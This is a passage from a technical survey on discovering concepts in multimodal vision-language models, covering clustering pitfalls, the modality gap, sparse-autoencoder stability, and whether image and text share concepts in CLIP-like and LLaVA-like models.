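The first number differs by 4 between modalities, and the second differs by 1 between topics. If k-means with *k* = 2 splits the vectors by modality, each vector is 0.5 from its cluster's centre, and the within-cluster sum of squares is 4 × 0.5² = 1. If it splits them by topic, each vector is 2 from its centre, and the sum is 4 × 2² = 16. K-means minimises this sum, so the split by modality is much better by that measure, even though the second number identifies the topic perfectly in both photos and text.

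With a modality offset of *g* and a topic offset of *t*, the sum of squared distances to the cluster centers is *t*² for a split by modality and *g*² for a split by topic, so splitting along the larger offset gives the lower sum. Asking for four clusters does not help, because each would contain one topic in one modality. Subtracting each modality's average vector does help, because the storm photo and the storm text then coincide. The result also depends on where k-means starts. If it starts from the two photos, it gets stuck at the split by topic. Researchers usually try several starts and keep the lowest sum, which would discard that split when *g* is larger than *t*.

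Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues (2026) observed a similar effect in real models in *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics*. They scored clusters by V-measure, which is 100 when the clusters match known categories perfectly. A model trained in the standard way on images and captions had a gap of 0.47 and scored 12.98. With a new training objective, the gap fell to 0.03 and the score rose to 23.63. Another variant reduced the gap to 0.12 but scored only 12.99, so the size of the gap can't be the whole explanation. In a more direct test, they closed the gap in a model of video, audio and text by shifting its existing vectors, without retraining, and the score rose by 17.5 points.

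### Choosing the number of clusters, the features and the layer

K-means needs *k* in advance. A popular way to choose it is to plot the within-cluster sum of squares against *k* and look for an "elbow", the point after which more clusters bring little improvement. Schubert shows that these plots look much the same for three clear groups, for a single round cloud and for evenly spread points.

Other rules also find groups where none exist. The silhouette score compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. On Schubert's evenly spread data, it selected four clusters. The variance ratio criterion selected 20 when the maximum was 25. A corrected version of the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra clusters, did select one. Many rules, including the silhouette score, cannot select a single cluster, so they can't test whether the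 data contains any groups.

Vielhaben and colleagues instead use the model to choose the number of concepts. They add concepts until their combined directions account for half of the squared length of the classifier's weight vector for a class. This links the number to the model's decision, but the threshold of one half is arbitrary, and random directions would also reach it on average once they spanned half of the feature space's dimensions.

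The choice of features can matter as much as *k*. Researchers may use one vector per photo or one per patch, and they may subtract averages or rescale the vectors. In the storm-and-dog example, dividing the first number by 10 would make k-means split by topic. The choice of inputs matters too. Fel and colleagues note that if every photo in a dog dataset shows a dog's head, PCA may miss "dog head" because that concept hardly varies across the photos.

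When the data include both images and text, researchers must also choose the proportion of each. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained sparse autoencoders on seven mixtures of image and text vectors. The mixture strongly affected how many image concepts and text concepts they found, though the most heavily used concepts stayed much the same. A figure such as "80% of the concepts are visual" may therefore reflect the mixture the researchers chose more than the model.

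Studies also differ in which layer they use. Vielhaben and colleagues use the last hidden layer of a classifier because only linear operations follow it, so they can divide the output exactly among concepts. That reason does not apply to earlier layers. Finding a joint concept in a fused model requires a layer where image and text have already mixed, which rules out LLaVA's image encoder, for instance.

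### Why two-dimensional maps are poor evidence

Papers often use t-SNE or UMAP to reduce features from hundreds of dimensions to two and plot them as coloured groups. Both methods are designed to keep each point's neighbours close. The plots are useful for browsing, but a group in a plot is not proof of a cluster in the original features.

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that a t-SNE map cannot show how strongly the data are clustered. For two points at distance *d*, t-SNE computes exp(−*d*²/2σ²), where σ sets the size of the neighbourhood, and divides it by the sum of the same quantity over all other points. Adding a constant to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, which cancels, so the map stays the same.

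Suppose points in the same group are 1 apart and points in different groups are 3 apart. Their squared distances are 1 and 9, and the silhouette score is about 0.67, which indicates strong clustering. Adding 1,000 to each squared distance gives 1,001 and 1,009, so the distances become 31.64 and 31.76. The silhouette score falls to about 0.004, yet t-SNE can draw exactly the same separate groups. This case is realistic because independent noise in many dimensions adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance.

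Running UMAP repeatedly does not solve the problem. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) describes 1,000 UMAP runs on a three-dimensional Gaussian cloud, which has no separate groups. The maps were almost identical, and all had the same spurious dense and sparse areas. On another dataset, the number of apparent clusters changed from run to run. Adding 1% or 5% noise to the data before each run and taking the median map reduced the spurious structure. Distances between clusters on a map are also unreliable, although *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers commonly interpret them.

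Any claim based on such a map should therefore be supported by a measurement in the original space. For the modality gap, this measurement is the distance between the average image vector and the average text vector.

### Checking whether the clusters are real

The most common check is stability. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) describes the usual procedure. Researchers draw many subsamples of the data, or add a little noise, and cluster each version with the same *k*. They then match the clusters across runs and count how many points change cluster. Rerunning the method on the same data with different random seeds is a weaker test, since it only shows whether the starting point matters.

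Another check is to fit the centres or the dictionary on one part of the data and measure the fit on the rest, which reveals patterns that exist only in the first part. Researchers can also run the whole analysis on structureless data, such as evenly spread points or a copy of the feature matrix with each column shuffled separately. Von Luxburg notes that instability tends to rise with *k* even when there are no groups, so stability scores for different values of *k* also need to be compared with scores from structureless data.

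The evenly spread numbers show why the last check is necessary. Dividing them into quarters is the single best solution, so every start and every large sample gives nearly the same four clusters. These clusters also explain about 93.75% of the variance in new numbers from the same range. They are stable and fit new data, and only the comparison with structureless data shows that this is exactly the result to expect when there are no groups.

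The split by modality would pass all of these checks. The best of several starts always gives the same split, and new photos and texts would fall into the same two clusters. The split explains 16/17 of the variance, or 94%, compared with 71% for points spread evenly over the same 4-by-1 rectangle. The clusters are real, but they don't separate storms from dogs. Von Luxburg gives a similar example with three groups, two of them close together. K-means with *k* = 2 reliably merges those two, so the result is stable even though *k* is wrong.

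Sparse autoencoders are often unstable, meaning that they learn different features when retrained on the same data. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of 131,000 features on the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. The dictionaries shared just 30% of their features. Stability also depends on how many features the autoencoder can use for each input. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable when the limit was 64 per input, 56% when it was 128, and almost none when it was 256.

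A feature that is unstable, meaning it rarely reappears across training runs, isn't necessarily noise. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, a small language model. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in no more than 5%. The unstable directions differed between runs but spanned much the same subspace. Far fewer features were stable on an untrained GPT-2.

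To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in the same plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. Features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions describe a plane equally well.

Curved structures cause a similar problem. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that a language model arranges the days of the week in a loop. A sparse autoencoder may split such a loop among several features, each covering one stretch, and another training run may split it at different points. Both descriptions can be valid, but neither contains a single "day of the week" feature. Comparing whole subspaces between runs is therefore fairer than comparing individual directions, at least for concepts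 that need more than one direction.

A cluster that is stable and clearly stronger than those in structureless data may still not be interpretable, and the model may not use it. *FACE* (2025) warns that NMF can produce concepts that look meaningful but miss the features the model relies on, because NMF is optimized only to reconstruct activations accurately.

### A small example with SigLIP

Many of these difficulties appear in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery in multimodal encoders* (Puścian, 2026), a seminar talk at Warsaw University of Technology that presents work in progress. Puścian applied the method of Vielhaben and colleagues to SigLIP, a dual encoder like CLIP, using Flickr30k Entities, a set of captioned photos with boxes around the people, animals, vehicles and other things the captions mention. Because SigLIP's encoders do not interact, Puścian searched for six concepts in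 the image patches and, separately, six in the words of the captions.

Removing the two strongest directions during preprocessing reduced the distance between the average image vector and the average text vector from 0.918 to 0.085. After Puścian rotated one set of vectors to fit the other, the average similarity between matching image patches and phrases was 0.506 with the two directions left in and 0.206 without them. Much of the apparent agreement between image and text may therefore have come from these two dominant directions rather than from specific content.

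Puścian then measured whether an image concept and a text concept were active on the same photo–caption pairs. The correlation was +0.86 for clothing and +0.36 for people, but −0.24 for animals, −0.35 for scenes and −0.47 for vehicles. The clothing result is a promising sign of a shared concept, but six image concepts and six text concepts can be paired in 36 ways, so a high correlation for one pair should be compared with those for the other pairs and for shuffled captions. The negative vehicle result is odd because concepts that simply failed to match would have a correlation near zero. Puścian suggests that the image concept follows shape and texture while the text concept follows meaning. The image concept may instead represent background, which takes up less of the photo when a vehicle is present.

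Puścian also trained a simple classifier, or probe, to recognise the patches inside the boxes around vehicles. In one photo of a person on a bike, the evidence for "vehicle" came mainly from patches on the rider's body rather than the frame. In another, one concept covered the bicycle neatly, but the probe responded to a different concept that covered the rider and the ground. The boxes may partly explain this, since a box around a bicycle being ridden also contains part of the rider. Puścian lists this kind of probe bias among unsolved problems, along with noisy patch features and the lack of names for the concepts.

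## Whether image and text share concepts in a joint embedding space

Researchers who apply sparse autoencoders to dual encoders disagree about whether images and texts share concepts. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that almost every concept responds to only one modality. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, attribute nearly all of the match between images and captions to concepts that respond to both. Both groups studied CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2, so the disagreement probably comes more from their methods than from the models.

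### The modality gap

A dual encoder places image vectors and text vectors in a joint embedding space. *Mind the Gap* (2022) reported that a modality gap separates the two kinds of vectors in CLIP, so a storm photo and the caption "a storm at sea" do not end up side by side.

A variation on the earlier storm-and-dog example shows how a model can match images with captions despite this gap. The first number of each vector depends on the modality, the second on storms and the third on dogs:

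| | modality | storm | dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| storm photo | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| storm caption | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| dog photo | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |
| dog caption | −0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |

Each vector has length 1, so the cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product. The storm photo is closer to the dog photo (0.36) than to its own caption (−0.36 + 0.64 = 0.28). The model still picks the right caption, because it only has to choose among captions and the dog caption scores −0.36. More generally, adding the same vector *m* to every caption changes a photo *x*'s dot product with each caption by the same amount, *x*·*m*, and leaves their order unchanged.

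The distance between the average photo and the average caption is 1.2 in this example. The largest possible distance between vectors of length 1 is 2. Dhimoïla and colleagues measured 0.72 for CLIP and 1.08 for SigLIP2 on image–caption pairs from the web.

There is no agreed explanation for the gap. *Mind the Gap* gives an explanation in three parts. A neural network maps its inputs into a narrow cone, even before training and even if the inputs are random noise. Two encoders with different random starting weights have different cones, and CLIP's training objective then preserves the separation. However, *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) found that a gap emerges even when training starts without one, and attributes it mainly to images and captions containing different amounts of information. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) removed several suspected causes in an idealised experiment, still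 found a gap at the end, and attributes it to the training objective itself. According to *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026), the mechanism behind the gap is still not understood.

The modality gap complicates concept discovery, whatever its cause. An autoencoder has to reconstruct the information in each vector about modality as well as content, and it can do so by learning separate concepts for images and text.

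### Concepts that respond to one modality

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 600,000 vectors of photos and captions from each of four models: CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. They gave each concept a modality score:

modality score = mean activation on images / (mean activation on images + mean activation on texts)

A concept active only on images scores 1, one active only on texts scores 0, and one equally active on both scores 0.5. In all four models, most scores were close to 0 or 1, with a smaller group around 0.5. Weighting each concept by its average activation, or energy, put almost all of the weight at the two extremes.

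To check whether the concepts were stable, they trained five autoencoders with 4,096 concepts each on SigLIP2, changing only the random seed. They compared two autoencoders at a time by matching concepts one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity. This average was only 0.16. But the 512 most used concepts, which carry about 99% of the total activation, had a stability of 0.92, so the other 3,584 can average at most about 0.05. Some of these rare concepts still seem meaningful, such as ones for yaks and Valentine's Day hearts, but another training run may not find them.

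The main concepts are therefore unlikely to be accidents of one training run, though the method could still be producing the split between modalities.

If images and texts activate different concepts, something else must explain how the model matches them. Papadimitriou and colleagues propose that pairs of concepts act as bridges. For an image concept *i* and a text concept *j*, the bridge score is

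*B*ᵢⱼ = (mean of *z*ᵢ × *w*ⱼ over matched pairs) × (cosine similarity of the two directions)

where *z*ᵢ is the activation of concept *i* on the image and *w*ⱼ that of concept *j* on its caption. The score is high if the two concepts fire on matching inputs and point in similar directions. In the example above, an autoencoder might learn one concept for storm photos, (0.6, 0.8, 0), and another for storm captions, (−0.6, 0.8, 0). Their cosine similarity is 0.28. If half of the pairs are about storms and both concepts have an activation of 1 on those, the bridge score is 0.14. Real bridges can be less tidy. A visual concept for surfboards, for instance, connected to a whole cluster of related descriptions.

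Leaving aside constant terms, the rebuilt image vector is the sum of *z*ᵢ*d*ᵢ and the rebuilt text vector is the sum of *w*ⱼ*d*ⱼ, where the *d*s are directions of length 1. Their dot product is the sum of *z*ᵢ*w*ⱼ(*d*ᵢ·*d*ⱼ) over all *i* and *j*. The bridge scores therefore add up to the average similarity of matched pairs, and each score is the contribution of two concepts to that average. The scores contain no information about mismatched pairs, so two concepts that are active for every photo and every caption can have a high bridge score without helping the model match captions to photos.

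Another result suggests that some single-modality concepts are less separate than their activations imply. Papadimitriou and colleagues used each concept's direction to classify vectors as images or texts. Many directions did little better than chance, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, so they contain almost no information about modality, even though their concepts activated almost exclusively on images or on text.

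They trace this to the autoencoder's cut-off. Suppose storm photos score 0.8 along a storm direction, storm captions score 0.6, and the autoencoder sets everything below 0.7 to zero. The storm concept is then active only for photos, although the captions score nearly as high. Calling it an image concept would describe the autoencoder's output correctly but give a misleading picture of the model.

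### Rewarding shared concepts during training

Dhimoïla and colleagues start from what they call the iso-energy assumption. It says that a shared concept has the same average squared activation on images as on texts:

mean of *z*ₖ² over images = mean of *z*ₖ² over texts

This condition does not guarantee a shared concept, because a feature that fired on storm photos and, just as often and as strongly, on dog captions would also meet it. The training term is stricter. It rewards the autoencoder for high cosine similarity between the image's feature activations and the caption's in each matched pair.

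They add this term to a matching-pursuit autoencoder, which finds the concept that best fits the vector, subtracts that concept's contribution, and repeats on what is left. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) introduced this design and reported that the early steps account for modality-specific content and the later ones find content common to images and texts, without any reward for matching.

The weight of the new term has to fall in a narrow range. In tests on CLIP, the term had almost no effect at weights below 0.0001, and at weights above 0.001 the autoencoder always developed features that fired on every input. Such features make the two lists of activations more similar but don't represent any specific concept. Dhimoïla and colleagues used a weight of about 0.0001 and saw no such features.

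To measure which concepts connect the modalities, they divide the bridge scores into two groups. Functional alignment is the total for pairs of concepts in which at least one responds to both modalities, divided by the total for pairs in which neither does. A value above 1 means that two-modality concepts are involved in most of the similarity between images and their captions. They also deleted all one-modality concepts and measured how often the model still picked the right match out of 256. The results, as given in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, are:

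| Model | Functional alignment, ordinary | Functional alignment, with term | Ratio | Matches lost by deletion, ordinary (points) | Matches lost by deletion, with term (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.33 | 4.23 | 12.9 | 22.4 | 12.5 |
| CLIP-L | 1.57 | 4.09 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 4.07 | 16.02 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| OpenCLIP-L | 8.74 | 16.58 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| SigLIP | 1.37 | 2.18 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
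| SigLIP2 | 0.71 | 1.48 | 2.1 | 0.7 | −0.6 |

(OpenCLIP is an independently trained version of CLIP, and "L" marks the larger models.)

The gain in functional alignment is more than tenfold only for the smaller CLIP model, although the paper's text describes it as that large across models. For the other five models, the gain is between 1.6-fold and 3.9-fold.

### Does the added term create the result?

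Some increase in functional alignment is almost guaranteed, whatever the model is like, because the term rewards an image and its caption for activating the same concepts, and functional alignment measures how much such concepts contribute. The definition is also generous, because it counts a bridge between an image-only concept and a two-modality concept in favour of sharing.

Dhimoïla and colleagues used artificial vectors made from known concepts to test whether the added term invents shared concepts. In one dataset, each shared concept had nearly the same direction in both modalities, so the iso-energy assumption held. The ordinary autoencoder recovered the true activation patterns with a matching accuracy of 0.29, and the added term raised this to 0.52. In the other dataset, the directions differed and the assumption failed. Accuracy was 0.83 without the term and 0.81 with it, so the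 term did not appear to invent shared concepts.

This control is useful but limited. An accuracy of 0.52 is still far from full recovery. The two datasets are also quite different, and a real model could easily fall between them.

The deletion test depends less on the training term, because finding the right match also requires low similarity to the wrong ones, which the term does not reward. In the paper's more detailed results, deleting the one-modality concepts changed the success rate by less than two points for five of the six models. CLIP's rate fell from 88.2% to 76.0%, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's statement that the deletion does not harm performance. On COCO, a dataset the autoencoders had not trained on, the success rate fell by an average of 5.2 points across the six models.

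These percentages are for vectors that the autoencoder has rebuilt, and rebuilding loses information. CLIP's original vectors gave the right match 97% of the time, compared with 88.2% for the rebuilt ones. The two-modality concepts can therefore account for most of the matching ability that remains after rebuilding, but not necessarily for all of CLIP's original ability.

Subtracting each modality's average vector is simpler and preserved matching even better, raising the success rate by one point on average. But it left the image and text vectors with visibly different distributions, whereas deleting the one-modality concepts brought the distributions much closer together. The deletion is more useful as evidence of where the shared information is than as a way to improve the model.

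The best reply to the objection is the set of autoencoders that Dhimoïla and colleagues trained without the added term. For every model except CLIP, the ordinary version lost at most 3.9 points when they deleted the one-modality concepts, and its functional alignment was above 1 for four of the six models. Even on CLIP, two other common types of autoencoder, TopK and BatchTopK (the type Papadimitriou and colleagues used), lost only about five points without the term, less than the matching-pursuit version lost with it. So the term is not necessary for finding shared concepts that support matching, and adding it does not always give the best result.

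Another measure, only loosely connected to the term, checks whether one-modality concepts point in directions that separate images from texts and two-modality concepts point in directions that do not. The term improved this score for all six models, but only by 0.2 to 6.8 points. Overall, the evidence that shared concepts exist is fairly good, but the size of the improvement in functional alignment deserves less weight.

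### Two correct descriptions of the same vectors

The storm and dog vectors show how both studies could be right. One possible dictionary has a separate concept for each of the four vectors: storm photo, storm caption, dog photo and dog caption. Each concept responds to only one modality, and a single concept is enough to represent each vector.

Another dictionary consists of "photo" (1, 0, 0), "caption" (−1, 0, 0), "storm" (0, 1, 0) and "dog" (0, 0, 1). The storm photo is then 0.6 times "photo" plus 0.8 times "storm", and the storm caption is the same sum with "caption" in place of "photo".

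Both dictionaries rebuild all four vectors exactly, but they differ on the deletion test. The separate dictionary has nothing left once its one-modality concepts are removed. Removing "photo" and "caption" from the shared dictionary leaves (0, 0.8, 0) for both the storm photo and its caption, which closes the gap and preserves the matching.

Whether an autoencoder learns separate concepts for image and text or shared ones depends on its restrictions. A tight limit on the number of active concepts favours separate concepts, because each vector then needs only one concept instead of two (one for the topic and one for image or text). A small dictionary favours shared concepts. For 1,000 topics, the separate dictionary needs 2,000 concepts, while the shared one needs 1,002 (one per topic, plus one each for image and text).

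The shared dictionary also shows why weighting by activation can make one-modality concepts look dominant. Each vector uses 0.6 of a modality concept and 0.8 of a topic concept. With 1,000 topics, the two modality concepts would account for 43% of all activation, despite being only two of 1,002 concepts. Dhimoïla and colleagues similarly found that most concepts in real models responded moderately to both modalities, while a few very strong ones responded to only one. These strong concepts pointed in nearly the same direction and were never active together, so they behaved like slight variations on a single "image" or "text" signal.

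Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, prove that if matched image and text vectors are sufficiently similar, and a dictionary with completely separate image and text concepts can rebuild them, then so can a dictionary in which every matched pair shares at least one active concept. This second dictionary uses at most one more active concept per vector. But it may need an extra entry for every matched pair in the data, so the theorem does not show that a compact shared dictionary exists.

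Their own training method encourages sharing with a penalty, the sum of √(*z*ᵢ² + *w*ᵢ²) over all concepts. The penalty is 2 if an image and its caption each activate a different concept with strength 1, but √2, or about 1.41, if they both activate the same concept with that strength. The method also gives each modality its own constant term, so the autoencoder does not have to use concepts to reconstruct the gap between the modalities. Compared with standard autoencoders, the method found more two-modality concepts and left fewer features unused, both for CLIP and for CLAP, a similar model for audio and text.

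More basically, the same concept may point in slightly different directions in images and texts. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained one autoencoder on image vectors and another on text vectors for each of four models. They matched image features with text features by how strongly their activations correlated on paired inputs, then compared the directions of the matched features. In CLIP, an image feature and a text feature for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 but a cosine similarity of only 0.58. Even features with correlations of at least 0.8 generally pointed in somewhat different directions.

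The modality gap probably does not fully explain these differences, because the autoencoders had constant terms, which can absorb a fixed offset between images and texts. Random variation between training runs may explain part of the differences, but Papadimitriou and colleagues found a similarity of 0.92 between runs, which suggests that this variation is small for commonly used concepts.

Lee and colleagues argue that forcing the two baseball features into one makes the reconstruction less accurate. They prove that when activations are very sparse and the dictionary has room for two entries per concept, reconstruction is more accurate with separate entries. If they are right, an image feature and a text feature can have the same meaning but different directions in the embedding space. Whether they count as one concept or two then depends partly on how "concept" is defined.

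### How definitions change the count

Papadimitriou and colleagues compute a concept's modality score by averaging its activations, while Dhimoïla and colleagues average the squared activations. If a concept fires equally often on images and texts but four times as strongly on images, its score is 4/5, or 0.80, by the first method and 16/17, or 0.94, by the second.

The cut-off matters even more. Dhimoïla and colleagues count any concept with a score between 0.05 and 0.95 as two-modality, which includes this concept, although a test that required scores near 0.5 would class it as an image concept. They report that their results are not very sensitive to the cut-off, because most scores are close to 0, 0.5 or 1. The cut-off is therefore less likely to explain the disagreement than the type of autoencoder or the weighting by activation.

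Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, apply a different measure, the modality dominance score, to both the individual numbers in CLIP's output vectors and autoencoder features. To score a feature, they divide the size of its value for an image by the combined size of its values for the image and the matching text, then average this ratio over about 10,000 pairs. They classify features within one standard deviation of the mean score as cross-modal.

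This rule is relative, so a feature's label depends on the other features. If every score in a model lay between 0.90 and 0.98, features near the middle of that range would count as cross-modal even though images dominate them. The score also ignores the sign of the values, so a feature whose value is always +1 for photos and −1 for captions scores 0.5, even though its sign is enough to tell the two apart perfectly.

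The text of the paper describes cross-modal features as the majority, but its table of deletion results lists only 44 of the 1,024 features as cross-modal, with 426 image-dominant and 554 text-dominant. These counts are also hard to reconcile with the one-standard-deviation rule. For 96% of scores to be more than one standard deviation from the mean, nearly all of them would have to be just beyond it, in two very narrow groups, whereas Yan and colleagues describe a spectrum of scores in CLIP. So neither the claim of a majority nor the count of 44 is good evidence of how many features images and texts share.

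The labels seem to be informative, but the effect is small. Deleting the image-dominant features reduced image classification accuracy from 77.6% to 75.0%, while deleting the same number of random features reduced it to 75.7%. For text, deleting the text-dominant features reduced accuracy from 71.3% to 68.3%, while deleting random features reduced it to 69.3%.

None of these scores measures whether the images and texts that activate a feature have the same content. The imaginary feature that fires on storm photos and dog captions would count as two-modality on all of them. Kaushik and colleagues use a separate model to measure how similar in meaning those images and texts are, giving more weight to the pairs that activate the feature most strongly. The score is zero if the feature does not fire on both modalities. This score is closer to what people usually mean by a shared concept, but it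 depends on how well the separate model measures similarity.

### Training a model to have shared concepts

Researchers can train a model to use concepts shared by image and text, instead of searching for them in a finished model. In *Cross-Modal Conceptualization in Bottleneck Models*, Alukaev, Kiselev and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier that first reduces each image to a list of yes-or-no concepts and then predicts the answer from that list alone. A second network does the same with a text about the image. Training penalizes disagreement between the two lists, which pushes both networks towards concepts that can be predicted from either the image or the text. After training, the classifier uses only the image.

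They scored the concepts on disentanglement, which is highest when each concept corresponds to at most one known attribute, such as the colour of a shape:

| Dataset | Disentanglement, standard model | Disentanglement, cross-modal training | F1, standard model | F1, cross-modal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial shapes | 0.60 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Birds | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
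| Chest X-rays | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The improvement is clear for the artificial shapes but small for real images, and the models became slightly less accurate on all three datasets. The bird result is also easier to achieve than it looks, because a program wrote the captions from the same list of attributes that the scoring uses. Only the X-rays came with texts written by people. A radiologist who answered ten questions about the X-ray concepts rated them somewhat higher than those of a competing method (0.72 versus 0.66).

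Training of this kind can produce shared concepts but discourages joint ones. For example, the penalty would discourage a concept for the irony of a storm photo captioned "lovely weather", because neither the photo nor the caption is enough to predict it alone. The studies of CLIP and similar models also cover only shared concepts, since dual encoders do not fuse their inputs. Dhimoïla and colleagues leave open whether fused models have a similar structure.

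## Concepts inside language models that take images as input

In a model such as LLaVA, image and text are parts of one sequence, so a single feature can depend on both. Each layer of the language model updates the vector at a position using only that position and earlier ones. If the image comes first, the caption therefore cannot affect the vectors at the image positions. A joint concept, such as the irony of a storm photo captioned "lovely weather", would have to appear at the text positions, where the vectors can contain information from both the image and the caption. Most research on these models has looked for simpler features that link a picture of a thing to the word for it.

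### Multimodal neurons

The search for these concepts began with a spider neuron in CLIP. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) compared it to neurons in the human brain that respond to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name. CLIP could also often tell that a photo came from San Francisco, but OpenAI found no San Francisco neuron and suspected that the information lay in a direction or a more complex structure in the model's activations.

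That work also presented written words as images, so the sharing it found is between photos and pictures of words, not between image and text inputs. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) later found that photos and pictures of words align strongly only in the deepest layers of vision encoders, after objects and written words have each become recognisable.

Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, studied a model that joins BEIT, an image encoder trained without any text, to GPT-J, a language model trained on text alone. Both stayed frozen while a single matrix connecting them was trained to produce captions. When Schwettmann and colleagues converted the matrix's outputs to the nearest words, these matched the photos no better than words from random vectors did (19.17 against 19.22 on CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to rate how well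 a text fits an image). The translation from images to words therefore had to happen inside GPT-J, not in the matrix.

The researchers estimated how much each GPT-J neuron contributed to the first noun in each caption by multiplying the neuron's activation by the gradient of the noun's score. They then found which words each of the top 100 neurons favoured. One neuron fired on horses and favoured "horses", "racing" and "ponies". Among neurons that favoured recognisable English words, the CLIPScore between those words and the photos was 23.43, compared with 21.74 when neurons and photos were paired at random. Most of the top neurons were in layers 5 to 10 of 28. Removing the 6,400 highest-scoring neurons, about 1.4% of the total, cut the noun's probability by 80% on average, while removing as many random neurons from the same layers barely changed it.

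Some of this follows from how the neurons were selected. Neurons chosen for their effect on the word "horse" will tend to favour related words, and removing them will tend to make "horse" less likely. A more independent check compared the image regions that activated each neuron with the outlines of objects. The selected neurons matched the outlines better than random neurons did in all 12 categories tested. The selected neurons are good candidates for concepts shared between text and images, because GPT-J learned their links to words from text, and photos now activate them. But the experiments used photos as input, so they don't show whether the same neurons fire when GPT-J reads about horses.

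### From the word "dog" to twenty concepts

*A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* looks for directions instead of single neurons. Its method, CoX-LMM, studies one word at a time:

1. Choose a word, such as "dog", and collect the photos for which both the model's caption and a human caption contain it.
2. For each photo, record the internal vector at the position where the model first produces "dog".
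3. Put these vectors into a matrix and factorise it into 20 directions, the candidate concepts, with a code for how much of each direction each photo uses.
4. Describe each concept in two ways. Find the five photos that use it most, and multiply it by the model's output matrix, which turns a vector into a score for every word in the vocabulary. Keep the 15 highest-scoring entries, minus word fragments and words such as "the".

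The main experiments used DePALM, which joins a frozen CLIP image encoder to the frozen language model OPT-6.7B through a small trained connector. The vectors came from layer 31, the last layer before the output matrix. For "dog", the method separated hot dogs from animals. Other concepts stood for black dogs, brown dogs, long hair, puppies, dogs at play, herds, and dogs with cats.

Parekh and colleagues compared three factorisations (semi-NMF, k-means and PCA) with a baseline they call "Simple", which does no factorisation and uses some of the recorded "dog" vectors themselves as the dictionary. They measured overlap, the average share of a concept's words that also appear in another concept's list:

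| Word | Simple | k-means | PCA | Semi-NMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Bus | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Train | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Cat | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

Low overlap is desirable only if the words are also relevant. PCA had almost none, but its words fitted the photos clearly worse than those of the other methods. To measure the fit, Parekh and colleagues took new photos, found the most active concept for each, and computed the CLIPScore between the photo and the concept's words (here on a scale where human captions score between 0.7 and 0.8):

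| Word | Random words | Simple | Semi-NMF | Human captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.519 | 0.546 | 0.610 | 0.783 |
| Bus | 0.507 | 0.667 | 0.634 | 0.736 |
| Train | 0.496 | 0.642 | 0.646 | 0.727 |
| Cat | 0.539 | 0.589 | 0.627 | 0.798 |

The scores hardly changed with image encoders not trained on captions. For "dog", semi-NMF scored 0.611 with an encoder trained to classify images and 0.602 with one trained to fill in missing parts of pictures. This fits Schwettmann and colleagues' finding that much of the translation into words happens inside the language model.

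### How much the choice of word decides in advance

One objection is that CoX-LMM records vectors when the model is about to say "dog", so we would expect the concepts to decode to dog-related words anyway.

The objection can be made precise. Let *z* be a recorded vector, and let *w*(dog) and *w*(*x*) be the rows of the output matrix for "dog" and for some other word *x*. If the model picks its highest-scoring word, then *z*·*w*(dog) is greater than *z*·*w*(*x*) for every *x*. A k-means concept is an average of such vectors, so the same inequality holds for it, and "dog" must be its top word. Semi-NMF rebuilds *z* by adding concepts in non-negative amounts. For every other word *x*, at least one of the concepts it uses must therefore score "dog" above *x*. (Both arguments ignore reconstruction errors and a normalisation step before the output matrix.)

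Comparing the concepts with random words cannot answer this objection, because almost any list of dog-related words will fit dog photos better than random words. The Simple baseline is more informative, since it decodes "dog" vectors without discovering anything. Averaged over the four words, semi-NMF beat random words by 0.114 and Simple beat them by 0.096. In LLaVA the margins were 0.087 and 0.086. Simple therefore achieved most of the advantage over random words without any factorisation, and nearly all of it in LLaVA. Semi-NMF adds variety, as the overlap scores show.

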